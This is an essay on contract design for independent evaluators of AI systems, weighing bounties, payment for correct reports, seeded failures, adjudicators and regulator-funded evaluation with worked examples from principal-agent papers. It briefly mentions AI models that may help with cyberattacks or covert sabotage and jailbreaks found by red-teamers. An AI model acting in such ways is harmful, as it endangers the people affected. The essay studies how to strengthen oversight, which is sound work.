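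Payment for a clean result is worse, because a careful evaluator works harder and gets paid less often. An evaluator that finds a failure loses 3 by reporting it, so it has an incentive to stop before it finds anything. Few developers would offer such a contract openly, but a flat fee plus the hope of repeat business can have the same effect. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them. Outside evaluators have since proposed minimum conditions for independence, which cover results-based pay and when evaluators should withdraw from a job.

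A bounty for a qualifying failure rewards the evaluator for reporting what it finds and, if the bounty is large enough, for working carefully. An evaluator will search only as long as it has a reasonable hope of success. The main drawback is risk, because even a careful evaluator earns nothing 76% of the time, so a small organization with salaries to pay may refuse the job. Adding a flat fee makes the job more attractive without changing the incentive to search.

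Payment for a correct report gives the same incentive as the bounty, since careful work earns 0.38 more than careless work under both. It also protects an evaluator that honestly finds nothing. But it costs the commissioning party 11.28 on average, compared with 2.88 for the bounty, because it pays out whenever there was nothing to find. A cheaper version is a bond, where the evaluator deposits 12 and loses it if a failure comes to light after a clean report. Few non-profit evaluators could afford the deposit.

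### Problems with bounties

A bounty for the first finding is worth less to each evaluator if others are looking too. If all the evaluators search equally carefully and those who find the failure are equally likely to be first, the bounty needed to make a careful search worthwhile rises from 9.7 for one evaluator to about 16 with one rival and 39 with four. OpenAI's $25,000 jailbreak prize would justify about 27 hours of extra work for someone searching alone, but only about seven hours for someone with four careful rivals.

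Bounties also attract weak claims. Suppose it costs 0.1 to write up a worthless finding, and the judges wrongly accept one such claim in 20. With a bounty of 9.7, the claim earns 0.48 on average, well above the cost of writing it up. The commissioning party can prevent this by asking for a deposit of about 0.41 with each claim and keeping it if the judges reject the claim. With a bounty of 4, a deposit of about 0.11 is enough. Such deposits would do little to deter an honest evaluator with a fair chance of being right.

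If the contract pays for every failure, an evaluator can report one weakness as ten. The simplest remedy is to pay for each cause rather than each prompt, so that findings the developer can fix with a single repair earn one bounty. Severity is harder to settle because an evaluator gains by exaggerating it, a developer gains by playing it down, and many cases are unclear. In the red-teaming study with 20 participants, about one attempt in six was ambiguous.

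An evaluator that cares about its reputation may instead keep quiet about borderline findings, because everyone sees the mistake if the judges reject one, but nobody sees a finding it never reported. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, analyze a similar problem with advisers who recommend risky projects. They prove that the cheapest way to encourage an overcautious adviser is to compensate it when a recommendation fails, rather than pay a bonus when one succeeds.

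Suppose an evaluator reports only findings that it is at least 50% sure of, and is 75% sure of them on average. To make reporting a finding it is 50% sure of worth 0.2 more, the commissioning party could add a bonus of 0.4 for each confirmed finding, which would cost an average of 0.3 per report. Or it could pay 0.4 for each rejected finding, which would cost an average of 0.1 per report. The bonus costs more because most of it goes to findings that the evaluator would have reported anyway.

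Lukyanov and colleagues don't include hidden effort in their model, but they point out that compensation for rejected findings needn't be cash. Cash would encourage the worthless claims that a deposit is meant to stop. A commissioning party could instead promise not to publish rejected findings or count them against the evaluator when it awards the next contract.

### Paying for reports that prove correct

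Gerardi and Maestri (2012), in *A principal–agent model of sequential testing*, work out how to pay a searcher when even the findings are hard to check. In their example, a drug company hires scientists to find out whether a new drug has a harmful side effect. In each period, the scientists can run one test at a cost of c. A test reveals the side effect with probability α if it exists, and never produces evidence of it otherwise. The company sees neither the tests nor the results. The search ends when the scientists report a side effect or reach the deadline. The company then sells the drug, with or without a warning, and everyone eventually learns the truth.

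The scientists can cheat in several ways. They can skip a test and say it found nothing, claim a side effect without testing, or find one and delay the announcement. The cheapest contract that prevents all of this pays only for reports that match the truth. If there is one test and p is the initial chance of a side effect, the payments are

correct report of a side effect: c / (p × α)

correct clean report: c / ((1 − p) × α)

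wrong report: 0

With c = 2, α = 0.8 and p = 0.3, these payments are 8.33 and 3.57. Scientists who skip the test expect 2.5 whichever result they report, because a claimed side effect is right 30% of the time and a clean result 70% of the time. If they run the test and report honestly, they expect to receive 4.5 and spend 2, which also leaves 2.5, so they have no reason to cheat. The company pays 4.5 for work that costs 2. Economists call the difference of 2.5 an information rent, because the scientists earn it only by knowing something the company doesn't.

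A second test is much more expensive. The formulas give a payment of 31.7 for a correct finding in either period and 5.57 for a correct clean report. The second test raises the company's expected payment from 4.5 to 13.0, but raises the chance of finding a side effect only from 24% to 28.8%. If the company could watch the scientists work, the second test would be worth buying whenever a finding saves more than about 32, but when it can't, that threshold rises to about 178. This is why Gerardi and Maestri find that hidden effort and hidden results tend to shorten the search. The best deadline is never later than it would be if the company could see everything, and may be earlier.

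More accurate tests can make the problem worse. If each test caught 95% of side effects instead of 80%, the rent for two tests would rise from 9.5 to about 30. One clean test would then almost settle the question, so the scientists would need a very large reward to run another. That would tempt them to skip the first test and collect the reward later.

The contract also has to stop scientists from holding back a finding. If money received one period later is worth 10% less, the payment is 29.3 for a finding in the first period and 31.7 in the second. The later payment is worth only 28.5 in the first period, so a scientist with a finding earns more by reporting it at once. Payments rise over time because hope of a finding falls, but never fast enough to reward delay.

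The company pays for a correct clean report to discourage false alarms. If it could verify a side effect immediately, it could drop that payment and keep the payments for findings. Many AI failures are easy to verify this way, because whoever commissioned the evaluation can rerun a jailbreak and see whether it works. Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2024), in *Rewarding success and failure*, call such findings hard information, in contrast to the drug scientists' soft reports.

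They find another reason to reward an unsuccessful search when the searcher also carries out the project afterwards and has private information about its cost. The reward then helps to separate searchers with different information, but it has to come with a larger reward for success. If a separate party does only the search, they favor simple payment for success. An AI evaluator is usually in that position, since it doesn't go on to build or deploy the system. They also cite cases in which clinical research organizations invented patient records, so the risk that an evaluator only pretends to work is real.

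### When harm comes to light late or never

A lack of reported harm is weak evidence that a clean report on an AI system was correct. A drug's common side effects soon show up in patients, but a rare failure in an AI system may not appear for years, and the developer may replace the system before it does. If a model helps with a cyberattack or an act of sabotage, it may be impossible to trace the harm back to the model.

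Suppose the commissioning party pays the same sum for every report that nothing has contradicted by the settlement date, and let v be the chance that a missed failure comes to light by then. The sum needed to make a careful search worthwhile is

1.6 / (0.3 × 0.55 × v)

This is 9.7 if every missed failure comes to light, 19.4 if half of them do and 97 if one in ten does. In the last case, the party would pay 97 after almost every evaluation, for a search that costs 2. Waiting longer raises v but delays the evaluator's payment, so the evaluator may ask for more.

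Gerardi and Maestri consider a version in which the truth never emerges after a clean report, so the company has to pay the same for a wrong clean report as for a correct one. With a single test and the same numbers, their conditions imply a payment of 11.9 for a correct finding and 3.57 for any clean report. The searcher's rent rises from 2.5 to 3.57, a fairly modest increase because the company still learns whether a reported failure was real. If it couldn't learn that, it would have no way to reward effort, since the searcher could send whichever report paid more without doing any work.

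Payment after deployment is therefore most useful for common failures that leave clear traces, such as frequent leaks of customers' data. For rare failures, the evaluator's pay should depend mainly on what people can verify during the evaluation.

### When skill is hidden too

The 2016 version of *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, by Halac and colleagues, fits rare failures better in one respect, because nobody ever learns the truth after an unsuccessful search. It also adds a second hidden fact, the searcher's ability. The commissioning party offers several contracts, hoping that the one the searcher chooses will reveal how able the searcher is.

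Suppose again that a round of search costs 2, a finding is worth 30 to the commissioning party, and a failure exists with probability 0.3. In each round, a skilled evaluator finds an existing failure 80% of the time and a less skilled one 40% of the time. The most efficient plan is for the skilled evaluator to search for one round and the less skilled one for up to two.

If the party could observe either the evaluator's skill or effort, it could get this plan and keep all the gains (Theorem 1). If it knew the evaluator's skill, it could charge an entry fee and pay the full 30 for a finding, so the evaluator would weigh the cost of every round correctly. If it could see effort, it could pay 2 for each round worked.

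When the party paying an evaluator can observe neither its skill nor its effort, a skilled evaluator can pretend to be less skilled. To keep a less skilled evaluator working into the second round, the party has to offer a bounty of about 24.4. It can also charge an entry fee of 0.93, which leaves the less skilled evaluator just willing to accept. But a skilled evaluator could take the same contract, work for one round and expect a profit of 2.93, so the contract meant for skilled evaluators has to offer an expected profit of at least 2.93.

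The party can save money by cutting the less skilled evaluator's contract to one round. The bounty then falls to 16.7, there is no entry fee, and a skilled evaluator that took this contract would expect to gain only 2. The party saves 0.93 on each skilled evaluator but loses 0.40 on each less skilled one, whose second round was worth more than it cost. The cut is worthwhile if more than about 30% of evaluators are skilled. If more than about 44% are, the party does best by offering the less skilled ones no contract.

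Theorem 2 shows that, in general, the skilled searcher works for the efficient length of time, while the less skilled one often stops too early and never works too long. Halac and colleagues show that the loss from stopping early disappears if success is certainly possible and the commissioning party still hires less skilled searchers. The loss should therefore matter less for jailbreaks, which experts almost always find, than for covert sabotage. The commissioning party can also reduce it by finding out how skilled an evaluator is before signing, for example with an announced test on seeded failures.

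The bounty in these contracts rises over time if money paid later is worth less, but only by enough to keep a less skilled searcher working. Searchers would therefore report a success at once even if nobody else could see it. Interest hardly matters in a contract that lasts a few weeks, so the bounty should stay the same.

An entry fee may be unrealistic for a small evaluator. An advance can create the same incentives if the searcher has to repay part of it after failing, as some authors do when they miss a publisher's deadline. But the evaluator still needs to have money to lose. If the hiring party can't charge anything, both kinds of searcher keep some profit. In the case that Halac and colleagues analyze, neither searches longer than is efficient, and both typically stop too soon.

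### Contracts that can end early

All these contracts have a known deadline. In practice, a developer might withdraw access halfway through, or an evaluator might leave for a better job. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that an early exit can make a sensible payment rule fail. In the paper's setup, a customer who can cancel at any time buys answers from an AI company that can secretly use a cheaper model.

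Paying for each success fails if the customer leaves after the first success. The company gets a single payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success. Paying a large sum for a perfect record fails if the customer leaves after the first mistake, because the company never gets paid. Paying by time fails if the contract has a fixed length, because the company earns the same with either model and saves money with the cheaper one.

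One solution is to pay the evaluator a fixed sum at the end of the contract if its record is at least as likely to have come from careful work as from careless work. For example, if a careful evaluator finds 80% of seeded failures and a careless one finds 25%, the evaluator is paid if it has found at least about 53% of them when the contract ends. If the sum is large enough, the evaluator does best by being careful, however the commissioning party decides when to end the contract.

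The paper's introduction mentions exits by either side, but in the formal model only the customer can leave. If the evaluator could leave too, a careless one, which has a 25% chance of finding the first seeded failure, could leave right after finding it and collect the full sum. A minimum search period prevents this.

### A worked contract

Bounties depend heavily on what the evaluator believes, because an evaluator that expects to find nothing needs an enormous prize. A bonus for seeded failures avoids much of this problem, since the evaluator knows that there is something to find. Suppose the commissioning party plants one failure that is as hard to find as a real one. If S is the bonus for finding it and R is the bounty for a real qualifying failure, a careful search is worthwhile when

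0.55 × (0.3 × R + S) ≥ 1.6

so 0.3 × R + S must be at least 2.91. With no bonus, R has to be 9.7. With a bounty of 4, S has to be about 1.71.

A careful evaluator's expected pay is about 2.33 either way: 0.24 × 9.7 with the bounty alone, or 0.24 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.71 with the bonus. For a single round, the planted failure makes the bounty smaller and the evaluator's income steadier, but it doesn't save money. If finding a real failure and finding a planted one are independent events, the chance that a careful evaluator earns nothing falls from 76% to about 15%.

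The contract also depends much less on a guess about how likely a failure is.

| Evaluator's belief that a failure exists | Bounty needed without a bonus | Bonus needed with a bounty of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9.7 | 1.71 |
| 0.15 | 19.4 | 2.31 |
| 0.05 | 58 | 2.71 |
| 0 | No bounty is enough | 2.91 |

If the commissioning party doesn't know what the evaluator believes, it could set the bonus at 2.71. This would be enough for any belief of 5% or more, and would cost only 0.80 more on average than a bonus of 1.71.

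With two rounds, the bonus does save money. As an earlier section showed, an evaluator needs a bounty of 38.5 to search carefully in both rounds, which costs about 11.1 on average. The following terms achieve the same for about 4.9:

- **Minimum period.** The evaluator searches for two rounds, or until it finds a qualifying failure. If the developer ends the work sooner, it pays the remaining bonuses in full.
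- **Bounty.** A qualifying failure earns 4.33 in the first round and 4 in the second.
- **Seeded-failure bonus.** The commissioning party plants a new failure in each round and pays 2.59 if the evaluator finds it.
- **Feedback.** The evaluator learns promptly whether a finding is real and what harm makes it serious, but not which failures were planted until the work is over.
- **Adjudicator.** An outside expert holds the list of planted failures and decides which other findings qualify.

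The extra 0.33 in the first round compensates the evaluator for the profit it gives up when an early finding ends the search. Without it, an evaluator that found a failure in the first round could earn about 0.25 more by hiding the finding until the second. After the developer repairs a failure, the parties can start a new search on the same terms.

The rule on feedback matters because an evaluator that knew it had found the planted failure would have only the bounty left to work for. In a single round, a bounty of 4 justifies 0.66 of extra work, well below the 1.6 that careful searching requires. Even without being told, the evaluator may guess that its first finding was the planted one. The commissioning party can reduce this problem by planting five failures in each round, worth about 0.52 each, so that there is usually more to find.

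The adjudicator makes the bounty more credible, and the evaluator depends less on the adjudicator's judgment than it would under a bounty alone. In a single round, a bounty alone would have to double if the evaluator thought a real failure had only a 50% chance of counting. With a bounty of 4, the same doubt raises the bonus only from 1.71 to 2.31. Nobody can dispute the severity of a planted failure, because the adjudicator has it on a list.

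A bonus for reporting planted failures rewards effort, but it doesn't ensure that the evaluator reports real ones. Suppose the bounty for reporting a real failure is 4, but doing so costs the evaluator future business worth 5, for a net loss of 1. An evaluator that can tell the two kinds apart will report the planted failures and withhold the real ones. In a single round, the bonus would have to be about 3.21 to make careful work worthwhile despite the lost business. With that bonus, an evaluator that found one failure of each kind but couldn't tell them apart would do better to report both, gaining 2.21, than to pick one at random, gaining about 1.10 on average. The bonus therefore encourages honest reporting only while planted failures look like real ones. A safer contract would also raise the bounty above 5.

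The bonus and expected pay depend on how hard the planted failures are to find. If a careful evaluator found the planted failure 95% of the time and a careless one 80% of the time, the bonus for a single round would have to rise from 1.71 to about 6.3. Expected pay would rise from 2.33 to 6.9, mostly for finding a failure that even a careless evaluator would usually find.

### If a regulator or a common fund pays

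An evaluator has less reason to please the developer if someone else chooses and pays it. A regulator or common fund could assign evaluators at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, and appoint them for several years so that they don't lose the next job over one unwelcome report. The bounty could then be smaller, because it wouldn't have to make up for lost business. The developer shouldn't be able to offer the evaluator other work during that time, because that could make the evaluator dependent on the developer again.

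A regulator should also buy more searching than a developer would. In the worked contract, the second round raises expected pay by about 2.6 and the chance of finding a failure by 4.8 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a finding prevents harm of more than about 53. A developer that bears 10% of the harm would pay for the round only if the total harm were above about 530. A regulator that counts everyone's losses would also pay for it when the harm is between about 53 and 530, so it should set a longer minimum period.

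Planting failures in the model becomes harder to arrange, because a regulator would need the power to make the developer do it, and the developer would know what it had planted. To keep the test hidden, the developer could make 20 altered copies of the model, each with a different failure, and the regulator could choose a few at random without telling the developer which. The adjudicator should be independent of both the developer and the regulator, since a regulator may want findings that justify its budget or a clean result that avoids a political fight.

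Bounties should come from a levy that all developers pay regardless of what the evaluators find. If each developer paid the bounties for its own system, the bounties would work like fines. That might encourage developers to fix failures before the evaluation, but it would also give them another reason to dispute every finding.

A regulator or fund is better placed than a developer to hold back part of the fee until after deployment, because it can collect reports of harm from many companies and will probably still exist in five years. This part should stay small for rare failures. A regulator that wants to rule out any payment tied to the verdict could drop the bounty and pay a bonus of 2.91 for finding each round's planted failure. The evaluator would then earn the same whether the system passed or failed, and would still have a reason to search carefully. But it would have no financial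 reason to report a failure it recognized as real, so the regulator would have to rely on the evaluator's professional duty and the threat of losing its license.
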